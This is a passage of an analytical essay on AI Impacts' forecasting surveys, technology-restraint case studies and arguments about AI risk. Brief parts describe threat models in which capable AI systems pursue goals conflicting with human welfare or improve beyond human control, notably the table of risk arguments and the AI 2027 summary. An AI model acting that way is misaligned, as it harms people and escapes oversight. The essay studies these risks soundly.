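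Levermore (2023), writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts as of February 2023. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that participants had expected about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for a task that AI had done and 0 for one it had not:

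> Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is zero, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if the predicted time until AI could do each task had been multiplied or divided by 1.5. Levermore concluded that the participants had done "a fairly good job".

This is too generous, because someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The result mostly shows that participants got the total number of tasks right. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gives a worse score, about 0.27 on average. But about 70% of the total penalty comes from six tasks that AI had done and to which Levermore's method assigned a 10% chance. These include transcribing speech, writing simple computer code and answering open-ended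 questions.

Part of that penalty is an artifact of Levermore's method. If the median participant gave a task a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he counted the forecast as 10% after five and a half years, though the real figure was probably higher. His verdicts are also partly subjective. When he changed his mind about two tasks, the score moved from 0.19 to 0.21, according to an edited version of the post from Rethink Priorities.

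### The record by December 2026

Several more dates have passed since then, and AI has done some tasks decades before participants expected. The next table gives the combined even-odds dates from the 2016 survey, except for the last task, which first appeared in 2023. Levermore judged the outcomes dated February 2023.

| Task | Even-odds date | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | not done by February 2023 | over 3 years too early |
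| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus, a program, beat top professionals in 2019 | about right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | not done by February 2023 | at least 1 year too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players using video of the screen | 2022 | not done by February 2023 | at least some months too early |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | done by February 2023 | about right |
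| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2023 | done by February 2023 | about right |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2024 | done by February 2023 | at least 1 year too late |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | done by February 2023 | at least 1 year too late |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top grade on a US history exam with essays in 2023 | nearly 3 years too late |
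| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | done by February 2023 | about 3 years too late or more |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | done by February 2023 | about 3 years too late or more |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 2026 | done by February 2023 | about 3 years too late or more |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | done by February 2023 | over 4 years too late |
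| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | a DeepSeek system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest in 2025 | about 25 years too late |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | about 2050 | Navier–Stokes, 2026 | over 20 years too late |

AI was faster than forecast on nine of these fifteen tasks, slower on three and roughly on time for three. Levermore found a similar pattern in 2023, with AI ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding and behind them in games and robotics. Since then, the largest forecasting errors by far have been in mathematics.

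The count exaggerates how often AI beats the forecasts, because a task forecast for 2050 may already have been done early but can't yet be late. It is also easier to show that a machine has done something than that no lab could. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 results pointed out that the definition of "feasible" makes this worse. If no lab has built a laundry-folding robot, perhaps none has tried hard enough, so strictly speaking events can show only that a forecast was too late. Levermore avoided this problem by requiring a public demonstration, but he may therefore have missed things that labs could have done.

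The 2022 list has the same tasks and gives similar results, with dates on average one year later than those from 2023. Yet 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates in the new surveys. This may be partly because the fitted curves can only give future dates. Levermore counted the Python task as done in February 2023, but the curves from that October's survey could still only give it a future date.

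By 2023 participants thought AI would more likely than not be able to do all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. This moved their forecast for the Putnam contest from 2050 to 2033 at the latest, which was still too cautious. Their software forecasts were better. They gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a website that takes payments and of fine-tuning a language model, both without human help. Coding agents were doing both by 2026.

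The even-odds date for AI to write a bestselling novel also moved earlier, from 2049 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and then to around 2030 in the 2023 survey.

### The long-unsolved problem

The most surprising task AI completed was one of the seven new ones in 2023. An AI system had to solve one problem from a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Participants expected this around 2050, slightly later than HLMI.

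On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The survey participants' forecast, made less than three years earlier, was off by more than two decades.

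The phrase about human input is open to interpretation. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea. But the dispute is about credit for one proof, and it doesn't make a forecast of 2050 any more accurate. There were other results that year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI by mid-August, including the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from Stephen Smale's list.

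Other forecasters also had trouble predicting this milestone. On the prediction site Metaculus (2024), the median date for AI to independently solve a Millennium problem was December 2035, although that question also requires the solution to be published in a journal.

### Tasks with slippery wording

Some tasks are missing from the table because their wording makes a verdict doubtful:

- **Publishable theorems (2059).** AI has to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and also come up with the theorems. The proving looks done, but choosing what to prove is less clear. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its model was not "posing interesting new conjectures", in a remark quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Sébastien Bubeck made a similar point in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), that the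 models "don't have broader agendas".
- **All Atari games (2025).** DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard test in 2020, but there are hundreds of other Atari games, and Levermore counted the task as not done.
- **A Top 40 song (2027).** The song has to be good enough to reach the chart, which depends heavily on who releases it.
- **Telephone banking (2024).** The machine must not annoy customers more than a human operator does, so a verdict would need a survey of its own.
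- **Go with human-sized practice (2034).** AI has to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. Companies have little reason to try this now that programs win easily with more practice.

The dates depend on how they are derived from the survey answers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2066 for publishable theorems and 2051 for the Putnam contest, because it uses the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions instead of the combined curves. For most tasks the two methods differ by a couple of years, which is too little to make a badly wrong forecast accurate.

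### What the misses say about HLMI

Even if AI can do many tasks much sooner than forecast, HLMI may not arrive early. It requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. AI could beat the forecasts on thirty tasks out of forty, and HLMI could still arrive after 2047 because robots can't wire a house. The errors go in both directions and vary from months to decades, so they don't support a simple correction, such as subtracting ten years from every forecast. Levermore also warned that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over several decades.

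The missed forecasts about mathematics still matter for the HLMI date. Participants expected the hardest mathematics to be automated around the same time as HLMI or later, and they gave AI research a later date than HLMI. Both kinds of work depend on abstract reasoning and code, where AI has advanced faster than they expected. If AI research also turns out to be easier to automate than they thought, automating it could speed up progress in slower areas, including robotics. 2047 therefore seems more likely to be too late than too early, though the task record can't show by how much.

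### How much foresight the researchers have

Some readers of the 2017 paper complained that it presented AI researchers as better forecasters than Grace believed they were. The abstract reports a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120 years, without commenting on the conflict between the two. In the discussion, Grace and her co-authors mention a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation, then give "reasons for optimism" about AI experts. They argue that progress in many technologies has been regular enough to extrapolate, and that averaging many people's predictions usually works better than relying on one person's.

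By contrast, Grace told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that asking machine learning researchers when HLMI will arrive is "probably pretty uninformative" and yields only "a small amount of evidence". She has also said that it once seemed plausible that researchers' opinions were a decent guide to the future, but that the survey more or less showed they were not.

The complaint is largely fair. A reader of the abstract would take the dates as expert knowledge, when the inconsistency between them was arguably the most important finding. However, the paper's supplement does report that every forecasting question was sensitive to framing, and its four other authors may have been more hopeful than Grace. The argument from averaging is also weaker than it looks, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that people share. A change of wording moves most people's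 answers in the same direction, and so does a shared belief about which tasks are hard, as the forecasts about mathematics showed.

Grace and her co-authors on the later surveys were more candid in their 2025 article, where they cite disagreement among participants and the effects of wording as signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop.

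## Case studies and arguments for AI strategy

From 2019 onwards, alongside its forecasts, AI Impacts studied how people treat technologies that are both valuable and dangerous, specifically whether they fix problems as they find them and whether they ever decline to build something. What to do about HLMI depends partly on the answers, so even a perfect forecast of when it will arrive would not be enough to decide.

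The work began with interviews. Bergal, Robert Long and other staff talked to Christiano, Shah, Hanson, and the AI researchers Ernest Davis and Adam Gleave, who were all relatively optimistic about AI being developed safely. Bergal (2020) reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five expected AI to improve without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that gradual progress lets developers notice problems early and fix them. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter that summarizes four of the interviews, Shah put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without further action by people worried about the long-term future. He gave a 70% chance of doom if AI did jump suddenly, but was much less confident in that number.

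These people were optimists only by comparison with MIRI. Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, which is a lot for one technology. AI Impacts also chose them for their optimism, so their agreement is little evidence of what other researchers think.

The interviews were more useful for showing what the optimism depended on. Bergal was struck by how few of the considerations were technical. One was whether developers would stop and correct a faulty system or patch it and release it again. This is a question about how organizations behave, and she thought economists or sociologists might answer it better than safety researchers. Shah said that historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies could change his mind.

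### Technologies that people declined to build

AI Impacts later did a few such studies. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about harms that wouldn't directly affect them. This definition includes a company that drops a profitable drug on ethical grounds, but not one that drops a drug because it doesn't work.

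AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases, all researched by Jeffrey Heninger, and names eleven others that AI Impacts had not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans. The staff found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then chose promising ones. They planned to answer a standard list of questions about each, but in October 2023 the list was still "forthcoming".

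Nuclear power is the most informative of the three, because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, from which the Japanese government has confirmed one radiation death. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit from avoided waste and accident risk was $0.2 billion.

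In the United States, companies stopped starting new reactors mainly because regulation had made them too expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that under different rules, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Using it to replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas would save about 2,000 lives but hardly any money. He doesn't compare nuclear power with wind and solar in this calculation. In his table, onshore wind and large solar plants cost less than the $60 per megawatt-hour that he thinks American nuclear plants could achieve, though wind and solar can't supply power around the clock.

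The second case is geoengineering, in particular spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In AI Impacts' other *Resisted Technological Temptation* page (2023), Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century. A single large country might gain about $10 billion a year. Before 2006 the subject was taboo, and scientists published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty. But environmental groups organized against the two outdoor experiments that researchers have tried to run since 2010, and neither went ahead. Governments won't use the technology without such experiments, and opponents resist them partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe.

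Local opposition has continued. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that a city council shut down an outdoor test of a machine that sprays sea-salt mist, a different way of reflecting sunlight. But Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a startup called Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulfur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. Heninger's page, published a year later, states that nobody was doing such outdoor experiments. The balloons are too few to affect the climate, but they suggest that a norm that stops university scientists may not stop an entrepreneur.

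The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that doing without them during the Covid-19 pandemic cost $1–10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million more deaths. It says they weren't used because people blame ethics boards for approving a study that does harm, but not for delaying one that would have done good. This is the least reliable of the estimates. An ethicist quoted in *Vaccine challenge trials present ethical issues to IRBs, HRPPs* doubted that such trials would save any time, because researchers would still have to test the vaccine's safety in older people and others at high risk.

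### What three hand-picked cases can show

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable and feasible. The nuclear case is such a counterexample, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that AI Impacts picked it by hand.

The three cases can't show how often people resist tempting technologies, because the staff looked for technologies that people had declined and didn't count the tempting ones that people adopted. AI Impacts had a similar problem when it studied technological jumps, but some of the trends it studied there had no jump, whereas people declined the technology in all three of these cases. A fairer test would start with a list, made by someone with no stake in the question, of technologies that looked valuable when they were new, and count how many were held back.

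Explaining why people resist is also difficult without cases where they didn't. The nuclear study is better than the other two in this respect because it includes France. The French government announced its nuclear program without public or parliamentary debate, whereas Italy put the question to voters just after a disaster. This suggests that who decides and when matters a great deal, though the comparison rests on only two countries.

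Some of the cases also fit the definition badly. Germans who wanted the plants closed feared accidents in their own country, which would have affected them directly. American power companies faced a ninefold increase in costs, so they had little temptation to resist. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from Heninger's research in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, which AI Impacts later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He considered this poor fit the biggest reason for doubt. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, for example, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have made more money.

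Korzekwa expected social norms to be powerful for AI too, especially norms against breaking safety rules. But he listed several differences. Companies can probably capture more of the value of AI than of geoengineering. Many people have already built careers on AI, so he wasn't sure that making the subject taboo would work. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but a data center that trains an AI system may look just like one that updates a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint that works as well as it did for nuclear power could still fail.

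### Grace's argument for slowing down

Heninger's three cases all appear in a longer list of technologies in Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which AI Impacts had published three months earlier. Grace complained that people who feared AI would destroy the world were willing to try to build a perfectly safe superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall pace, moving effort toward less risky kinds of AI, or halting some work until developers could be confident it was safe. She tentatively favored slowing down, but her main claim was that people should think about it.

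She replied to those who consider technology unstoppable that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Besides nuclear power and geoengineering, she listed fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Restraint doesn't always need a treaty either. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because it does them no good, and she argued that if AI is dangerous enough, good information alone might stop people from building it.

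The obvious objection is that a more reckless company or country will build it instead. Grace answered with a simple game. Alice and Bob each decide whether to build, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds, that player takes the other's ten units. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each player ten. These are Alice's average payoffs:

| Chance of destruction | Neither builds | Only Alice builds | Only Bob builds | Both build |
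|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no danger, this is an ordinary arms race, and Alice should build regardless of what Bob does. If destruction is certain, she should never build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, she should make the same choice as Bob.

With these payoffs, Alice should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 5% chance, which would make the game a plain arms race. But in this game the end of the world is no worse for Alice than losing everything to Bob, and Grace acknowledged that she made up the numbers. If destruction is more than 17 times as bad as losing to Bob, a 5% risk is enough to make Alice hold back, provided that Bob does too. If he builds anyway, she still does better by building, however bad destruction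 would be, because a second builder doesn't add to the danger in this game. The game is therefore a much stronger argument for an agreement to slow down than for one side slowing down alone.

Grace also made a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, Alice should put all her effort into safety, even though Bob is racing and she gives up any chance of winning. This makes sense because half of her safety work also makes Bob's AI safer. It is unclear whether a real rival would use that much of her work.

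Grace pointed out that rival countries with quite different cultures have often ended up with similar restrictions. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, even though there is no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This analogy is weak because modified babies would take decades to make a country more competitive, while AI can help a company or an army within months.

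Another objection is that with a delay, people now alive might miss cures that advanced AI would have found, and the world would spend longer exposed to dangers that AI could reduce. Grace replied that narrower AI could supply many of the medical benefits, and that a delay of even a couple of years would give safety research, politics and public opinion time to change. She also argued that regulators needn't understand AI to slow it down, since clumsy rules routinely slow things down.

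Clumsy rules also hold up useful work. One of her examples is a ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which by her account lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Korzekwa, similarly, called public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". So although many of the historical cases are good evidence that societies can hold a technology back, they give little reason to think that societies hold back the right ones.

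### What AI company employees asked for in 2026

Grace described slowing AI down as close to taboo among people working on AI safety at the time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier".

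The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. They accept much of the arms race objection, since they say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Grace had guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown. The statement is evidence against that guess, although a company that would rather not stop would also find it convenient to say that it can't unless everyone does. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

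An agreement to hold back is worth little if nobody can check whether the others are keeping it, and the tools for checking have not been worked out. Inspectors would also face Korzekwa's problem of telling one data center from another.

### Listing the arguments about risk

The case for slowing down depends on how dangerous AI is, and Grace also had doubts about the usual argument that it is dangerous. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022), published four months before her essay on slowing down, divided that argument into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the future will therefore probably be bad. Grace looked for holes in each step, and AI Impacts advertised the result as "sixteen weaknesses". *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein 2022) disputed them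 point by point. Grace's two essays are compatible, since the argument can have holes while the risk is still high enough to justify caution. In the later essay, she mentioned that about half of surveyed researchers were more pessimistic than she was.

Two years later she and two co-authors, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, collected ten arguments in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, breaking most of them into numbered steps with counterarguments underneath. Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, then tested the arguments on members of the American public. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. The table groups the arguments by how much they raised these estimates:

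| Argument | Main idea | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that others would find terrible | largest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention and spread of other dangerous technologies | largest |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | largest |
| Second species | People dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass people | middle |
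| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | middle |
| Inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | middle |
| Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work | small |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | small |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring large risks | small |
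| Expert opinion | Typical experts see a risk of around 5% | smallest |

None of the effects was large. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, which included the counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One reader suggested that some participants may have meant it was a good argument about music, but the result makes the other ratings hard to trust. Only about 45 of the 500 participants read each argument, so small differences in the ranking could easily be due to chance.

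The argument from expert opinion failed for a simpler reason. The median participant started at 11%, so learning that experts say 5% was a reason to lower the estimate. LessWrong readers who voted on the list in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also found this argument the least compelling. One cited AI Impacts' own surveys, in which small changes in wording move the experts' dates by decades. Another thought the counterarguments throughout the list were so weak that the staff couldn't have been talking to good critics.

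*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, warns against adding up the risks from its ten arguments to get a total, because several describe the same disaster in different terms. A reader suggested explaining how the remedies differ, to make the list more useful for deciding what to do. For example, making AI systems do what their operators want would help against AI with bad goals but not against operators who have bad goals themselves.

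## Use of the findings in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters have put AI Impacts' numbers into their own calculations, cited its results in their arguments, and learned its methods by working there, but the numbers have mattered less than one might expect. The most likely place to find them is a pair of reports that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in 2020, which dealt with the brain's computing power and the price of hardware. AI Impacts had been studying both for five years.

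### Carlsmith's report and Cotra's model

Several people at AI Impacts helped Carlsmith with his report on the brain. He thanked the project for sharing unpublished research, Grace for comments, and Bergal for research on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at body temperature to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Various experts told him that matching the brain would probably take far fewer FLOPS than this, which was one of his reasons for doubting that it would take more than 10^21.

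Carlsmith also used two of AI Impacts' ideas. The first was to draw curves through the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well, which show how better software makes up for slower hardware. The second was an argument about glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. Because neurons receive most of the brain's energy, AI Impacts thought it unlikely that glia carried most of the information with the remaining energy. He cited this in concluding that glia probably don't add much to the computing power required.

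AI Impacts' own estimate of the brain's performance, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), played almost no part in these forecasts. Its range converts to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, at least ten times Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis in a model of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an explanation of the model, Epoch AI divides it into two halves. One estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and the other estimates when a developer could afford that much. For the first half, Cotra made six guesses from biology and gave each a weight:

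| Comparison | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Training a network with one adjustable number for each byte in the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
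| What all brains have done since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

"Feedback" refers to how much experience the system needs to show whether a change has improved it. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six guesses are much too low. Every guess except the evolutionary one depends on Carlsmith's estimate of how fast the brain computes.

For the second half, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. In the model, the chance of transformative AI arriving was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

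AI Impacts' price trends may have informed Cotra's forecast. She wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018, close to AI Impacts' estimate for 2011–2017. But she expected faster progress, and the doubling time she assumed was almost exactly the 2.46 years that Epoch AI later measured for 2006–2021.

### The study Cotra didn't read closely

Cotra's assumption about algorithms turned out to be much less accurate. In 2013, the year before AI Impacts began, Grace published a study of algorithmic progress in six fields. Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure such progress, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. In an explanation reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she said she chose not to examine Grace's study in detail because it mostly predated the boom in neural networks and its results were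 hard to convert into the form she needed.

Cotra relied on a summary from Christiano, who thought Grace's results were consistent with the computation needed for a task halving every 13 to 36 months. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Cotra assumed slower progress than that because researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built yet. She said she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

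A 2025 review by John Crox compared these assumptions with later data. Cotra's model implied that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3 times. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective computation available for training was growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. To grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from the largest AI systems of 2020 to Cotra's middle guesses, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. (Her model is more complicated than this, because it limits spending and the fall in prices.)

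A closer reading of Grace's study could have corrected at most about half of this error. The fastest rate in Christiano's summary, a halving every 13 months, is a 1.9-fold gain each year. At that rate, effective computation would have grown a little over fivefold a year, and the same total increase would have taken about 17 years.

The brain estimate mattered much less. At Cotra's rate of growth, a tenfold increase in the computation needed adds less than two years. A brain estimate ten times higher would add somewhat more, because larger networks also need more training data. Even so, using the low end of AI Impacts' range would not have changed the forecast much. Errors in the computation requirement affected the forecast less than errors in prices, algorithms and spending, but according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she had spent most of her time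 on the requirement and relatively little on the other three.

### Citations in policy work and the press

Other forecasters have treated AI Impacts' price trends mainly as earlier work to improve on. Epoch AI listed them among several prior estimates and wrote that it was "not confident" in any of these, because they varied so much and used small datasets. It was especially skeptical of Bergal's rate for fused multiply-adds. She had followed only the best-value chips, which left nine data points, and Epoch AI thought that was too few. Epoch AI used a larger dataset but couldn't publish it, whereas anyone can download AI Impacts' spreadsheet of technological jumps.

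The surveys are more prominent in policy work, such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods from the research organization RAND. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the survey's date of 2047 in the first paragraph of their summary. They treat the move from 2060 to 2047 as one of several signs that forecasts are getting earlier, and they trust that shared direction more than any particular date.

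They also have reservations about the date, because optimists may be overrepresented among AI researchers, the wording of a question can change the answers by decades, and nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. Their source for the first reservation is a page about selection bias by AI Impacts, which also supplied the date.

Sarma and colleagues also have a reservation about the 2047 date. Earlier research had found that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, and the date still falls within this window. But the earlier surveys don't fit this pattern. The forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 38 years away in the 2022 survey, so if AI researchers do have this tendency, it is recent.

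Sarma and colleagues also misdescribe the survey's questions. They write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question was about when machines could do every job, whether or not employers used them. They also give an older definition of HLMI, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and attribute the 69-year gap between the two dates to the difference in wording. Participants in 2023 read a much stricter definition that covered every task, so the gap is harder to explain than the review implies. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and Sarma and colleagues checked it but left these mistakes in.

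They do little to weaken the review's advice to prepare for a range of possible dates. But the survey did not measure when employers will adopt AI, so an official who used the later date to plan for adoption would be misreading it.

Journalists have made simpler mistakes. TIME's profile *Katja Grace* reports a 10% chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task by 2027, "a decade earlier" than in the previous survey. That date had moved by only two years, from 2029, while the date for a 50% chance had moved by thirteen. The profile also says that all the researchers agreed on the need to prioritize safety research, but the survey found that 70% wanted society to prioritize it more than it did.

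The surveys have attracted attention, though attention is a poor measure of influence. Wiblin and Harris mentioned when they interviewed Grace that her paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 by one measure. AI Impacts lists 36 links from other websites under its About page, and 28 of them lead to Scientific American's article criticizing the survey or to copies and translations of that article.

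Grace defends the survey as a way to learn what AI researchers think, whether or not its dates are accurate. She told TIME that without it people might be more wrong about researchers' views, because they would listen to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter".

### Former staff and borrowed questions

The best-known former contributor is probably Kokotajlo, who worked on the histories of technological jumps. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems advance from those of the time to ones that automate AI research and improve very rapidly. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI's help in research will soon produce human-level AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their median dates later, toward 2030.

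*AI 2027* tells one story in detail, whereas AI Impacts would usually look for many comparable cases and count them. Supporters of such scenarios argue that critics have to identify the step they find implausible. Skeptics answer that many plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. The arithmetic supports the skeptics, since ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance have only an 11% chance of all happening. Still, Grace had told Filan in 2021 that she wanted more detail about how events would go, and *AI 2027* provides a lot of it.

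Bergal's influence is easier to document because her research appears in both Carlsmith's report and Epoch AI's comparison of price trends. Christiano had the most direct influence, since he advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's report and Cotra's model used his summary of Grace's study.

These connections may reflect how small the field was more than anything particular to AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded AI Impacts and employed both Carlsmith and Cotra. Christiano would probably have advised them even if he had not helped found AI Impacts. Years later, Cotra and Kokotajlo gave feedback on the RAND review.

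Others have adopted AI Impacts' survey questions more clearly than any of its other methods. The website AI Digest asked 421 people for forecasts of AI progress in 2025, using AI Impacts' definition of HLMI almost word for word. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, so the difference illustrates how much the choice of participants matters.

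AI Digest's forecasters did fairly well over one year. Their median was almost exactly right on two of five AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a good record over one year does little to show whose long-range forecast is right.

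### Epoch AI and the repeated panel

Epoch AI now does much of the trend measurement that AI Impacts once did, with a larger staff. Epoch AI regularly updates its databases on training computation, hardware, costs and power use. AI Impacts had the equivalent of about two full-time staff in 2018, while nine people wrote one of Epoch AI's economic models.

Epoch AI has also built a timelines model, the Direct Approach, which it describes as most similar to Cotra's. The main difference is that the Direct Approach starts from scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between the computation used to train a model and how well the model performs. The Direct Approach uses them to put an upper bound on the computation that transformative AI would need, then estimates a date from projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithms. As of March 2026, its median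 date was around 2033. A forecaster who works this way doesn't need AI Impacts' brain estimates, though hardware prices still matter.

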